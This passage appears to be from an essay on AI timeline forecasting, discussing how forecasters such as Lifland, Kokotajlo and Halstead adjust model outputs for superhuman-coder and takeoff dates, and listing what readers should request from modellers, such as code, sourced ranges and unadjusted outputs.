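Forecasters rarely publish a model's output as their own view. In April 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By December 2025 he was glad he had made the adjustment, because the new model's date was even later. In November 2026 he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that proves right, the unadjusted date will have been closer than the adjusted one. Because later evidence can reverse the verdict on an adjustment, forecasters should keep both the model's outputs and their adjusted forecasts, and score them separately.

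Adjustments can also go in opposite directions for different outputs. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted the model's forecast to put coding automation later and make takeoff faster, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing hardware. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. He noted that his intuition favoured earlier dates, as did private information that readers could not assess.

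Brendan Halstead's August adjustments are easier for another forecaster to reproduce or change because he wrote some of them as rules. To allow for AI's effect on hardware, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with all four options equally likely. To allow for bottlenecks that the equations miss, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length.

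Adjustments made before the model runs are the hardest to detect. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if the Bio Anchors report had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, its author might have changed other parameters until the answer sounded reasonable again. Nobody can test that suggestion now, which is another reason to record ranges before running a model.

### What to ask for

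| Ask to see | Why |
|---|---|
| The code for each version | A bug in the *AI 2027* model exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was automated |
| A source and date for every range | Cotra's least researched input caused most of her error |
| Runs that failed or that the modeller discarded | At most a few per cent of Kokotajlo's August runs match the speed-up that the November filter required |
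| Results from other structures | Changes to the equations caused about three of the five years in the December 2025 revision |
| The output before any adjustment | Lifland's adjustment looked right in 2025 and doubtful in 2026 |
| Evidence that would change the forecast, named in advance | Kokotajlo's list from December 2025 let readers check his revision in April |

If a reader can get only one of these, the code is the most useful. With it, she can try other ranges and equations and count the failed runs herself, but she will still need the modeller to explain where the numbers came from.
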